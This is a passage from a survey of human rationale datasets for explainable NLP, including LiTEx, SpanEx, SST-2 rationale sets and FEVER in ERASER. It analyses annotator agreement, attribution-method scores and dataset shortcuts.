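People can accept the same label for different reasons. *LiTEx* sorts the three explanations for each of its 1,002 pairs into eight kinds of reasoning. Some use only the text, such as noticing that two words are synonyms or that the premise doesn't mention something, while others depend on outside facts or social norms. On a separate set of 201 explanations, two annotators agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.862, so the categories are fairly clear.

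For 61.2% of the pairs, the explanations fell into more than one category. The variation was greatest for entailment, where 78% of pairs had more than one kind of reasoning, compared with 57% for contradiction and 48% for neutral. A few long explanations each contained several reasons, but most of the variation was between people.

Highlights capture this variation poorly. In one *LiTEx* example, two people both marked "sweatshirt" and "tank top", but one argued that people don't normally wear the two together, and the other that nobody would wear a tank top in Alaska. In another, people gave essentially the same reason but marked different words. Comparing highlights therefore doesn't reliably show whether two people had the same reason. Explanations that depended on outside knowledge also had short highlights, because that knowledge wasn't in the text.

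*LiTEx* also tested whether highlights help language models write explanations like those people write. GPT-4o first predicted which words people would highlight, then wrote the explanation. Its explanations were no closer to the human ones than when it had only the sentences and the label. They scored 0.269 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences, compared with 0.272 without the highlights. With a description of the eight kinds of reasoning, the score rose to 0.323. This is only indirect evidence about human highlights, because the model predicted the highlights itself.

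*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) applied the same categories to two other inference datasets, LiveNLI and VariErr, where annotators explained labels they had chosen themselves. In both, the most common category was absence of mention, which is the hardest kind of reason to highlight.

Variation between people also makes agreement scores less useful for judging written explanations. Camburu and colleagues compared one annotator's sentences with those of the other two using BLEU, another measure of word overlap, and got 22.51 out of 100. One of their models scored 22.40 against the same two references, but when they read a sample of its explanations for correctly labelled pairs, only about 35% were correct. They concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task and used human grading instead.

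### Relations between words

Even a complete list of the important words can omit the reason for a label. Camburu and colleagues imagine a method that extracts "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors". A reader can't tell from this list whether the model paired "woman" with "person" and "mountain" with "outdoors". The reader also can't tell whether the model learned that every woman is a person or, wrongly, that every person is a woman.

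*Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (2022) trains a model to label separate phrases of the hypothesis, using e-SNLI highlights as extra training data. The researchers used a highlight only if its words formed one unbroken phrase in the hypothesis, because scattered highlights did not consistently match the phrase labels they needed.

SpanEx, a dataset by Ray Choudhury and colleagues, addresses the problem by having annotators link phrases across the two sentences. It includes 3,865 SNLI pairs, each with links from three trained professional annotators. Each link is labelled synonym, antonym or hypernym, which here means that one phrase is more general than the other. In the dog example, the hypernym link between "dogs" and "animals" supports entailment because the more general term is in the hypothesis. The one between "dogs" and "puppies"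 supports neutral because the more general term is in the premise. "Running" and "sitting" are antonyms. A phrase without a partner, such as "to catch a stick", is called a "dangler".

These links suit neutral pairs better than highlights do, because annotators can use a dangler to show that something is missing from the premise and can link "child" to "daughter". But the links reveal the label even more directly, because annotators again knew the label and the rules allowed antonym links only in contradictions.

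The annotators agreed more on the general location of links than on their exact boundaries. For the longer phrases, all three drew an identical link in 3,225 cases, while 6,889 links came from only one annotator. If links that share at least one word at each end count as the same, the figures are 5,617 and 989. When all three linked identical phrases, they usually chose the same type, with a Fleiss's kappa (a measure of agreement among more than two annotators) of 0.85. The rules made agreement on type easier by limiting the choices. For single words and other very short phrases, the annotators often picked different links, which Ray Choudhury and colleagues regard as complementary reasons.

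*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares explanations made of single words, word pairs and span pairs on SpanEx and e-SNLI. The researchers began with three attribution methods: attention, integrated gradients and Shapley values, which average a word's effect on the prediction over many combinations of the other words. Variants of these methods scored pairs of words, one from each sentence. An algorithm then looked for groups of words with strong connections and turned neighbouring words in each group into spans. The researchers gave each kind of explanation about the same number of words to keep the comparison fair.

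The table gives the results for a BERT classifier on SNLI, as mean average precision in percent. High is good.

| Explanation | Scored on | Attention | Integrated gradients | Shapley values | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span pairs | Links | 57.4 | 39.4 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| Word pairs | Links | 37.0 | 35.1 | 29.0 | 23.4 |
| Span pairs | Words | 78.3 | 76.5 | 75.6 | 77.0 |
| Word pairs | Words | 79.6 | 73.2 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
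| Single words | Words | 77.6 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 76.3 |

Span pairs based on attention did far better than random ones at finding the right links, but those based on Shapley values did worse than random. The attribution method mattered at least as much as the form of the explanation. Every kind of explanation scored close to its random baseline when the test was only to find the right words. The random baseline for this test was above 70%, far higher than in ERASER, so the two sets of results aren't comparable. The difference between word pairs and single words was clearer with BART, another pretrained model. Word pairs scored between 76% and 86% on finding the right words, while single words scored 66% to 74%, about the same as random selection or worse.

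Span pairs agreed better with people but never scored best on comprehensiveness, which Sun and colleagues measured as the share of predictions that change when the explanation is masked (higher is better). Across twelve comparisons, covering both models, all three attribution methods, and FEVER as well as SNLI, single words scored best in seven and word pairs in five. Sun and colleagues suggest that a span often includes words that complete a phrase but contribute nothing to the prediction. In "through a field", for instance, "field" may be the only word that matters to the model. Span pairs were best at preserving the prediction when the rest of the text was masked in seven of the twelve comparisons. In nine, they were also the most helpful to a second model trained to predict the first model's answers.

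## SST-2: one sentiment dataset with several competing sets of rationales

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews. It divides each sentence into a tree of phrases, from the whole sentence down to single words, and people scored the sentiment of every phrase. SST-2 leaves out the neutral sentences and labels the rest positive or negative. Neither version has marked rationales, so researchers who test explanations on SST-2 have to get them elsewhere, and the "correct" evidence for a sentence differs from paper to paper.

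Carton and colleagues computed rationales from the phrase scores. *Are Multilingual Sentiment Models Equally Right for the Right Reasons?* (Jørgensen, Caccavale and colleagues, 2022) used trained annotators. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) recruited crowd workers of different ages and ethnicities. Chiang and Lee had crowd workers mark the same sentences under seven different instructions. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) had a language model choose the rationale words.

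| Set | Sentences | Who chose the words | Sentence label | Amount marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carton and colleagues | 9,620 | An algorithm, from phrase scores | Not used | 35% of words |
| Chiang and Lee | 100 | Three screened crowd workers per sentence | Given | 21% to 45% of words |
| Jørgensen and colleagues | 250 | Two trained annotators per language | Given | About 30% of words in English |
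| Jakobsen and colleagues | 263 | One crowd worker from each of six groups | Chosen by the worker | 30% of words |
| Mihaila | 6,802 | A language model; two people checked some of the test sentences | Predicted by the model | About three words per sentence |

### Rationales computed from phrase scores

The phrase scores run from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive). The algorithm starts with the whole sentence and works down the tree level by level. It selects a phrase if its absolute score is higher than that of every smaller phrase inside it.

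An example review in Carton and colleagues' paper calls a story "surprisingly sincere" and praises its "awesome action photography". To use invented scores, suppose that "surprisingly" scored 0, "sincere" +1 and the two together +2. The phrase is stronger than either word, so the algorithm selects both. Now suppose that "awesome" and "awesome action photography" both scored +2. The longer phrase is no stronger than "awesome", so the algorithm moves down and selects only that word. The published rationale includes both "surprisingly sincere" and "awesome".

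The same procedure can go wrong with negation. If "good" had a score of +1 and "not good" −1, the two would be equally strong, and the procedure would select "good" without the "not". It also ignores the sentence's label, so a compliment in a negative review can be selected as evidence that the review is negative.

Carton and colleagues regard these rationales as exhaustive by design because they include all the words and phrases with strong sentiment. This reasonably describes what the algorithm collects, but the annotators whose scores it uses were rating sentiment and did not have to decide whether a phrase was evidence for the label of the whole sentence.

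*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) still uses the method on SST, but its summary of the rule leaves out the instruction to ignore the sign. Taken literally, the summarized rule could never select a phrase scored −2 that contained a word scored −1, because −2 is the lower number. This is probably just loose wording, but a program written from the summary would produce different rationales for negative reviews.

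*Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* (2021) instead builds rationales from the scores of single words, to train a better classifier. Only 56.7% of its training sentences contain a rationale word. *UNIREX* (2021), which presents a method for extracting rationales, describes its SST reference rationales as "human-annotated with respect to the gold label". That description would be misleading if the rationales were computed from phrase scores, because people would have contributed to them only indirectly. In a user study of fifty SST sentences, one of the methods compared in *UNIREX* matched the reference rationales closely but did less well with readers than that match would suggest.

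### Trained annotators in three languages

Jørgensen and colleagues took 250 sentences from the SST validation set, machine-translated them into Danish and Italian, and corrected the translations by hand. About one sentence in six needed a correction. Two native speakers with linguistic training then annotated each language version. They knew the correct labels and followed Zaidan and colleagues' 2007 guidelines, which asked for enough evidence to make a convincing case.

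The annotators marked the supporting phrases and ranked up to five single words by importance. In "A warm, funny, engaging film", for example, one annotator ranked "funny" first, "engaging" second and "warm" third. Cohen's kappa for the marked phrases was 0.73 in English, 0.71 in Danish and 0.64 in Italian. These figures measure agreement between two people, whereas the e-SNLI figure compares each person with a majority that includes them.

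To check whether the rationales were useful, the researchers asked nine people to guess the sentiment of 28 examples. They were right 82% of the time with the rationales highlighted and 70% of the time with plain text. The test was small, and the annotators had known the label when they chose what to highlight. In a sentence with both praise and criticism, highlighting only the praise reveals the label, whether or not the praise is good evidence for it.

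Which attribution method scored higher depended on the kind of annotation. Jørgensen and colleagues compared LIME with SHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values, on two multilingual models. On the marked phrases, SHAP averaged an area under the ROC curve of 68.5% and LIME averaged 66.0%, where 50% is chance.

For the ranked words, they used rank-biased overlap, which compares the first word in two lists, then the top two words, then the top three, and so on, giving each step less weight. If a method ranked "funny" first, "warm" second and "film" third, the overlap with the person's list would be 1, then 1/2, then 2/3. The researchers set the weights so that the first three ranks made up about 86% of the score. LIME averaged 51.1% and SHAP 49.5%. The differences between the methods are small, but they go in opposite directions on the two measures, even though the same people annotated the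 same sentences.

Neither method predicted the human marks very well. Jørgensen and colleagues fitted a simple model that used a word's importance score to predict whether people had marked it. On 50 held-out English sentences, the model was right for 70% to 74% of words, compared with 68% for always predicting that a word was unmarked. One reason is that people marked connecting words such as "and" in "deep and meaningful", which contribute little to a classifier's prediction.

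More accurate models matched people only slightly better, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.15. The match was weakest in Danish, averaging 57.5% over both measures and both methods, compared with 59.5% in English and 59.3% in Italian. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that the models are not "equally right for the right reasons" across languages. A two-point gap is modest support for that conclusion, particularly since different people annotated each language and the models learned Danish and Italian sentiment from uncorrected machine translations.

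### The same sentences under seven instructions

Chiang and Lee studied how much such reference answers depend on details that papers often leave out, such as how the researchers chose and instructed their workers. They picked 100 SST-2 sentences with clear and correct labels. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw each sentence with its label and had to mark at least one important word. The experiment also covered CoS-E, the set of commonsense questions in ERASER.

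The first problem was finding workers who did the task properly. Mechanical Turk lets employers filter workers by approval rate, the share of their past work that other employers approved. Chiang and Lee tried minimum rates of 80%, 90% and 95%, and found obviously bad annotations at every level. Some workers marked only the opening words of a sentence, and others marked punctuation or missed plainly important words. Even some workers with the site's "Master" qualification consistently did poor work. Workers with approval rates above 80% left about 17% of the annotations for the commonsense questions empty, although the instructions warned that empty answers would be rejected.

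The researchers therefore ran a trial with ten similar tasks and hand-picked workers who spent a reasonable time on each task and gave valid answers. They tried not to favor any particular style of marking. Only these workers took part in the comparison of instructions, and three of them annotated each sentence.

Four vague instructions asked for either "words" or "parts" of the review that either "support" the sentiment or are "critical for predicting" it. A fifth, more precise instruction told workers to mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence in the reviewer's sentiment. The other two combined a vague instruction with four worked examples, which showed either a few key words or longer, complete phrases.

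The table gives the average share of each sentence that workers marked and the agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, between their marks and five attribution methods applied to a BERT classifier. Smooth gradients average the gradients from several slightly altered copies of the input, and occlusion measures how much the output changes when a mask symbol replaces a word.

| Instruction | Share marked | Gradients | Integrated gradients | Smooth gradients | Occlusion | LIME |
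|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal would lower confidence | 21% | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Words critical for predicting | 29% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Parts that support | 32% | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Words that support | 36% | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Examples with key words | 36% | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Parts critical for predicting | 38% | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
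| Examples with long phrases | 45% | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

Workers who saw examples with long phrases marked more than twice as much text as those asked to consider the effect of removing each word. Stop words, which are common words such as "the" and "is", made up 28% of the words marked by the first group and 10% of those marked by the second. Asking for "parts" instead of "words" had no consistent effect, perhaps because workers saw no difference between the two.

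The choice of instruction also changes which method scores best. Integrated gradients score 0.47 and plain gradients 0.42 under the removal instruction, but under the long-phrase examples they score 0.34 and 0.41. Integrated gradients' agreement with the human marks falls almost steadily as workers mark more text, while that of plain gradients hardly changes. The cut-off rises with the average length of the human marks, so integrated gradients plausibly rank the few most important words well and the rest poorly. Occlusion closely resembles the removal instruction, yet it agrees with the marks made under that instruction much less than integrated gradients do.

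These scores are on the high side because Chiang and Lee compared each explanation with all three annotators and kept the highest kappa. They report no margins of error, and with 100 sentences some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The differences in how much text people marked are much larger.

Workers agreed with one another much more under the removal instruction than under the others, and adding examples to a vague instruction didn't increase agreement. Marks made under different instructions usually agreed poorly too, although the words chosen under the removal instruction tended to be a subset of those chosen under the others.

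Even with the same precise instruction, different groups of annotators can mark different amounts of text. Jakobsen and colleagues copied the removal wording for their own annotation of CoS-E, and their workers marked 33% of the words, compared with 20% in the original experiment. They used harder questions and different workers, and either could explain the gap.

### Annotators from six groups

Jakobsen and colleagues asked whether different groups of people mark different evidence and, if so, whose evidence the models match. They used Prolific, a website for research participants, to recruit six groups of workers, each combining one of three ethnicities (Black, Latino or white) with one of two age ranges (under 36 or over 37). For SST-2, each group had 26 people, or 156 in all. Each person annotated about ten sentences, so that each of the 263 sentences had one annotation from every group.

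These workers didn't see the official label. They chose positive, negative or no sentiment, then marked all the words they considered evidence for their choice. The researchers wanted to avoid making people justify someone else's judgement, as the e-SNLI workers had to, especially if the official label fitted the intuitions of some groups better than others.

But people who choose different labels will naturally mark different words. To separate disagreement about labels from disagreement about rationales, Jakobsen and colleagues compared rationales only for the 152 sentences on which all six groups chose the same label. This excluded more than 40% of the sentences, probably including many of the ambiguous ones on which groups might differ most.

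Among the remaining sentences, the words marked by young Black annotators agreed least with those marked by the other groups. The researchers then trained 16 language models of different sizes, including versions of BERT, on sentiment classification. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation and with attention rollout, which combines attention weights across all layers. For each group, they cut the explanation to the average share of words that the group had marked.

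With relevance propagation, the explanations matched older annotators better than younger ones among Black and Latino participants. Among white participants, they matched younger annotators better on SST-2, but not on DynaSent, a second sentiment dataset that contains customer reviews. Jakobsen and colleagues suggest this exception is partly because SST comes from Rotten Tomatoes, a film website popular with younger people. Attention rollout gave a similar pattern with more variation between models.

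With relevance propagation, the average token F1 across the 16 models was 0.29, and the average gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054. These figures don't separate SST-2 from the other datasets. The gap is almost a fifth of the average score, so it would matter if it came from differences in what people consider evidence.

It may instead come from differences in how much each group marked. If a person and a model each pick 30% of the words at random, their expected token F1 is about 0.30; if each picks 25%, it is about 0.25. The table shows the share each age group marked and which group the models matched better.

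| Dataset | Ethnicity | Marked by younger group | Marked by older group | Better matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Black | 25.1% | 32.1% | Older |
| SST-2 | Latino | 27.8% | 30.7% | Older |
| SST-2 | White | 32.7% | 29.1% | Younger |
| DynaSent | Black | 32.5% | 33.7% | Older |
| DynaSent | Latino | 29.8% | 31.5% | Older |
| DynaSent | White | 29.1% | 34.7% | Older |

In all six comparisons, the models more closely matched the group that marked more words, even in the one case where that was the younger group. On SST-2, choosing words at random would give expected scores almost 0.08 apart for young Black and young white annotators, which is more than the average gap between groups. This doesn't rule out real differences, and the marked shares include sentences that the researchers left out of the comparison. But token F1 can't show whether the models identify a group's evidence better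 or the group simply marks more words. Cohen's kappa would have removed most of the effect of marking more words.

By the same calculation, the explanations' average score may be little better than chance. People marked about 30% of the words in SST-2 and slightly more in the other datasets, so words selected at random would get a token F1 close to 0.3.

Agreement with human rationales tended to fall as models got larger, although Jakobsen and colleagues had expected larger models, which were generally more accurate, to agree more. On SST-2, the negative correlation was statistically significant with attention rollout but not with relevance propagation. Because the result depends on the explanation method, it could arise from the method working less well on larger networks. It is therefore not good evidence that larger models rely less on the words people consider important.

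Distilled models, small ones trained to imitate larger ones, agreed with people somewhat better on average. DistilRoBERTa, for example, had a token F1 of 0.36. The gap between groups didn't shrink with model size. Only one of the four distilled models had a smaller gap than average on both token F1 and IOU F1. A model that agreed well with a group's labels didn't necessarily agree well with that group's evidence.

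The groups were hard to define. Many people recruited as Latino described themselves as white in the survey, and the researchers replaced participants whose answers didn't match. They note that such answers are not necessarily errors, since people can identify with more than one ethnicity. The study includes only models that classify text, not models that generate it, and trains them all with standard settings. With 26 people in each group, a few unusually thorough or careless annotators could noticeably change a group's average.

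Brandl and Eberle later used the same annotations differently in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*. They kept only the annotators who had chosen the correct label, averaged their marks, and counted a word as evidence if the average reached 0.5. They report about eight annotators for each sentence instead of six, probably because they included people whom Jakobsen and colleagues had excluded from their analysis but kept in the published data. Averaging gives a convenient single reference for scoring a language model's self-explanations, but it discards words that only a minority marked, so the differences between groups, which were the reason for collecting the data, largely disappear.

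### Rationales written by a language model

All of these human-marked sets are too small to train a model on. To build a larger set, Mihaila used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. He first compared four language models on HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset with human rationales, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the human marks best. He then tried seven prompts on SST-2, with 30 human-marked sentences as a guide.

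With the best prompt, the model's marks had a precision of 0.58, a recall of 0.77 and an F1 of 0.69 against the human marks. The model thus marked about a third more words than people did, and people had left roughly four in ten of its marked words unmarked. Mihaila kept a sentence only if the model also predicted its correct label, and spot-checked the results. This produced rationales for 5,971 training sentences and 395 validation sentences.

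It is less clear who wrote the rationales for the 436 test sentences. The main text of *Learning to Explain* describes two people annotating the test set independently. But according to the appendix, two people independently verified a subset of rationales that the language model had written, 195 of them for SST-2. Their agreement was 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, where, as with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

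*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 SST-2 sentences with the same alpha of 0.84. Its main text also describes the test annotations as human, but its appendix again refers to people verifying a language model's rationales. If the appendices are right, calling these rationales "human-annotated" hides the important difference between writing rationales and checking a model's.

When two people mark a sentence from scratch, their agreement is a sign that the text itself led them to the same words. If they both start from the same proposal, they can agree simply because neither changed it. Consider sentences of 18 words in which the language model has marked three. Suppose that both checkers accept 60% of the proposals without any change, and that in the other 40% one checker removes a word while the other adds one. They disagree on two words in each of those sentences, or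 on 4.4% of all words. Chance alone would produce disagreement on 27.8%, so alpha is:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{0.044}{0.278} \approx 0.84$$

The two checkers in this example never make the same correction, yet their agreement matches the published alpha of 0.84. The real checkers may have been much more careful, and people working from scratch could also reach that alpha, so we can't tell from the number alone which happened. The alpha is higher than the kappa of 0.73 between the trained English annotators, but this is weak evidence of quality because those annotators had no shared starting point. A better check would be to have other people mark the same sentences without seeing the proposals, then compare the two sets of annotations.

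There is some indirect evidence that a language model's suggestions influence people. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people used a five-point scale to rate how plausible an answer to a question was. Some also saw an argument for the answer, an argument against it, or both. Arguments written by language models shifted people's ratings. Accepting highlighted words is a different task from weighing an argument, so the size of the effect may differ.

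Mihaila trained a small network, ExpNet, to predict human marks from BERT's attention weights. For the SST-2 test, it was trained on HateXplain and CoLA, a grammar dataset for which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the training rationales. If the SST-2 test rationales began as proposals from the same model, ExpNet could score higher because it had learned which words that model tends to mark.

ExpNet had a token F1 of 0.398 on SST-2, compared with 0.350 for the best of thirteen other methods and 0.347 for LIME. But the other methods could mark only three words per sentence, the average rationale length in the training data, while ExpNet could choose how many to mark. ExpNet's recall was 0.660 and its precision 0.285, so it marked more than twice as many words as the reference rationales contained. LIME had a recall of 0.301 and a precision of 0.408. ExpNet therefore had the higher F1 because it marked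 more of the text, even though a smaller share of the words it marked were correct.

LIME-LLM is a version of LIME that makes altered copies of a text by having a language model replace words, instead of deleting them, so that the copies read naturally. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it had an area under the ROC curve of 0.681 on SST-2, compared with 0.665 for integrated gradients and 0.510 for ordinary LIME. It scored 0.682 with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, so the result probably does not depend on using a Claude model for both the explanations and the reference answers. With GPT-4.1, however, the score fell to 0.578. Integrated gradients had the highest area under the precision-recall curve, at 0.483 compared with 0.425 for LIME-LLM.

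Ordinary LIME was almost at chance in this test, but it scored about 0.67 on the same measure with the English rationales from Jørgensen and colleagues. The two studies also used different classifiers and sentences, so the rationales may not explain the gap.

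## FEVER: sentences that support or refute a claim

FEVER tests whether a system can check a short factual claim against Wikipedia. Its annotators had to find evidence before they could choose a label, whereas the e-SNLI workers and some of the SST-2 annotators received the correct label and then looked for words to justify it. The sentences recorded in FEVER are therefore closer to the annotators' actual reasons for their labels.

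### How annotators wrote and checked the claims

Thorne and colleagues took sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. An annotator received one of these sentences and wrote claims about the page's subject, each containing a single fact. The annotator could also use the opening sentences of linked pages, which allowed slightly harder claims. Annotators then altered the claims by paraphrasing or negating them, substituting part of them, or making them more general or specific. Some of these changes made a claim false or impossible to check. In trials, most annotators struggled to write negations that did more than add "not", so the researchers changed the interface to highlight that word and discourage its use. The result was 185,445 claims averaging 9.4 tokens.

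In a separate stage, annotators who knew which page a claim came from, but not which sentence, labelled it as supported, refuted or "not enough information". For the first two labels, they also recorded the sentences they needed. Under the guidelines, they had to judge whether those sentences alone, without their own knowledge, would give them strong reason to believe the claim true or false. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can have two nationalities.

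Under these instructions, annotators only had to find enough evidence to support or refute a claim, not all of it. They also had little time to look for more, since the researchers advised them to spend at most two or three minutes on each claim.

### Alternative evidence and missed evidence

Some claims need several sentences together. To confirm that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States, a reader needs one sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's rank. Other claims have alternatives, where either of two sentences would be enough. FEVER records each alternative as a separate evidence set, and a system needs to find only one complete set. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, write this rule formally. If $\mathcal{A}$ contains the evidence sets for a claim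 and $P$ the sentences a system has found, the system succeeds when

$$\exists A \in \mathcal{A} : A \subseteq P$$

In the original dataset, 16.82% of claims require a combination of sentences, and 12.15% have evidence from more than one page.

Thorne and colleagues measured agreement on the labels by having five annotators label each of 7,506 claims, which gave a Fleiss's kappa of 0.6841. For 1% of the data, they also had expert annotators search all of Wikipedia, without a time limit, for every sentence that could serve as evidence. Compared with the experts' selections, the ordinary annotations had a precision of 95.42% and a recall of 72.36%, so they included few bad sentences but missed more than a quarter of the good ones. Most of the low-recall cases were claims like "Akshay Kumar is an actor", for which an expert found 34 sentences, mainly from lists of his films.

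A model is penalized for selecting evidence that the annotator missed. Suppose two equally long sentences each support a claim, but the annotator marked only the first. A model that selects only the second gets a token F1 of 0, and one that selects both gets 0.67 because half of the text it selected counts as wrong.

The experts' check also roughly indicates the highest score a model could get by finding all the valid evidence. A model that chose exactly the experts' sentences would have a precision of 72.36% and a recall of 95.42% against the ordinary annotations, for an F1 of about 0.82. The limit is probably higher when the model reads only one page, because some of the sentences the ordinary annotators missed were presumably on other pages.

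Thorne and colleagues saw this problem in their own results. They examined 961 answers from their first system that had been counted as wrong, and in 21.85% of them the system had found evidence that the annotators had missed. They recommended having people check such apparent errors. The organisers of the 2018 competition did so, but their additions to the test set don't improve ERASER, whose test claims come from the original validation set.

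### The ERASER version

DeYoung and colleagues simplified the task considerably:

| | Original FEVER | ERASER version |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 185,445 | 110,190 |
| Labels | Supported, refuted, not enough information | Supported, refuted |
| Text to search | Introductions of Wikipedia pages | One document, with 12 sentences on average |
| Claims with evidence in more than one document | Included | Removed |

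They also made new splits, with 97,957 claims for training, 6,122 for validation and 6,111 for testing. No document is in more than one split.

Claims labelled "not enough information" have no marked evidence, so there would be nothing to compare an explanation with. They are also awkward to train on, because someone has to choose what text to show the model. Thorne and colleagues tried random Wikipedia sentences and sentences from the page most similar to the claim. Random sentences were easier to recognise as insufficient, but a model trained on them did worse in the full system, where it had to handle related sentences that neither supported nor refuted the claim.

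Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, found a more extreme case of this with scientific claims. A model trained on examples where a fixed placeholder stood in for insufficient evidence recognised the placeholder perfectly, but failed on all 54 test examples where the evidence was related to the claim and people had confirmed it was insufficient.

Dropping the third label avoids this difficulty but makes the deletion tests harder to interpret. In the original task, a model should answer "not enough information" when all the evidence is removed, but in ERASER it must still choose between supported and refuted. If it tends to answer "supported" without evidence, removing good evidence for a supported claim may barely change its confidence. The rationale would then get a low comprehensiveness score, which normally means that the model didn't rely on it.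 Carton and colleagues found that removing the human evidence had less effect on supported claims than on refuted ones. The difference largely disappeared when they adjusted for the model's predictions on empty text.

ERASER reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.854 for FEVER's evidence, the highest of any of its datasets. It comes from only 24 documents, while every other dataset with a reported kappa has about 100 or more. If the reported spread of 0.196 is the standard deviation across documents, the margin of error is about 0.08 either way. The kappa measures how well choices made by members of the ERASER team match the existing evidence, not how well the original annotators agreed with each other. Marking whole sentences also raises the kappa, since two people who choose the same sentence automatically agree on every word in it.

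### Why the evidence is easy to match

The table shows how well four select-then-predict models did on the ERASER version. The sentence pipeline is an older design that, like BERT-to-BERT, selects whole sentences.

| Model | Trained on human evidence | Label F1 | IOU F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-to-BERT pipeline | Yes | 0.877 | 0.835 | 0.812 |
| Sentence pipeline without BERT | Yes | 0.691 | 0.540 | 0.523 |
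| Lei and colleagues' design | Yes | 0.719 | 0.218 | 0.234 |
| Lei and colleagues' design | No | 0.718 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

BERT-to-BERT's IOU F1 of 0.835 on FEVER is its best on any ERASER dataset. It scored 0.704 on e-SNLI and only 0.416 on MultiRC, where the texts are about as long as FEVER's.

FEVER's claims closely resemble their evidence because annotators wrote them from Wikipedia sentences. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the word overlap between claim and evidence is 69% for supported claims and 59% for refuted ones, and that the evidence for 87% of claims is a single sentence. A model can therefore often find the evidence by choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the claim.

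The pipeline also has only about 12 sentences to choose from in each document, and the marked evidence covers about 20% of the text. Like the annotators, it selects whole sentences, so when it finds the right one, it also gets the boundaries right. Lei and colleagues' design can select any words and did much worse, even when trained on the human evidence. Its token F1 was 0.234, whereas marking an entire document as evidence would score 0.33 if 20% of the text were evidence. The comparison with the pipeline isn't entirely fair, because computing limits kept the researchers from using BERT in Lei and colleagues' design for FEVER.

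The training data also helps, because its 97,957 claims refer to only 2,915 documents. The pipeline trains on each document with about 34 different claims, so it can learn how the choice of sentence depends on the claim.

In the original task, a system first has to find the right page. Thorne and colleagues' first system retrieved five pages per claim, and these pages contained a complete set of evidence for only 55.30% of the claims that needed it. Search methods have improved greatly since then, but the size of the collection still matters. Pavlíček and colleagues had a language model check claims from FEVER and two similar datasets, and its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when they replaced small collections of annotated evidence with the full sources.

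Attribution methods did far worse than the pipeline at matching the human evidence. LIME had an AUPRC of 0.291, gradients 0.232 and attention 0.235, while random scores got 0.244. The classifier they explained had a label F1 of 0.870, so the low scores weren't simply due to a bad model. A marked sentence is about 30 tokens long, but a verdict may depend on a single name or date. A method that gives a high score only to the decisive word will rank most of the human evidence near the bottom.

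### Predicting the label from the claim alone

A model can get many FEVER labels right without reading any evidence. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims alone, and it labelled 61.7% correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They attribute this mainly to certain phrases. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" are in refuted claims, as are 88% for "failed to" and 90% for "yet to". These phrases came from annotators turning true claims into false ones. Discouraging annotators from using plain "not" may have made the problem worse by pushing them towards a few substitutes.

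A model could also use knowledge of the world to judge a claim without evidence. To estimate how much this helps, Schuster and colleagues trained a smaller model twice, once with word representations learned from other text and once with random ones. Accuracy was 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so most of the advantage over guessing remained without that knowledge.

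The shortcut of judging a claim without its evidence is at least as useful when the only labels are "supports" and "refutes", as in ERASER. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a RoBERTa model correctly classified 79.09% of claims with these two labels without evidence and 92.24% with it.

This weakens any inference from ERASER's scores about how a model uses evidence. A select-then-predict model needs the claim as well as the selected sentence, so its first network could find the right sentence while its second predicted the label without using it. Both label F1 and IOU F1 could then be high. The version of Lei and colleagues' design that was not trained on human evidence had a label F1 of 0.718, although none of the text it selected matched that evidence. It may have been relying largely on the claim.

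To make this shortcut useless, Schuster and colleagues built a symmetric test set. For each original pair of claim and evidence, they wrote a second pair with the same label but a contrary fact, then swapped the evidence between the two:

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Roth is an English actor | He is an English actor and director | Supported |
| Tim Roth is an American actor | He is an American actor and director | Supported |
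| Tim Roth is an English actor | He is an American actor and director | Refuted |
| Tim Roth is an American actor | He is an English actor and director | Refuted |

Each claim now appears both with evidence that supports it and with evidence that refutes it, so a model that ignores the evidence can be right only half the time. The set has 956 claim-evidence pairs based on 239 originals. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on ordinary supported and refuted claims to 58.3% on the new pairs. Two other models also fell below 60%.

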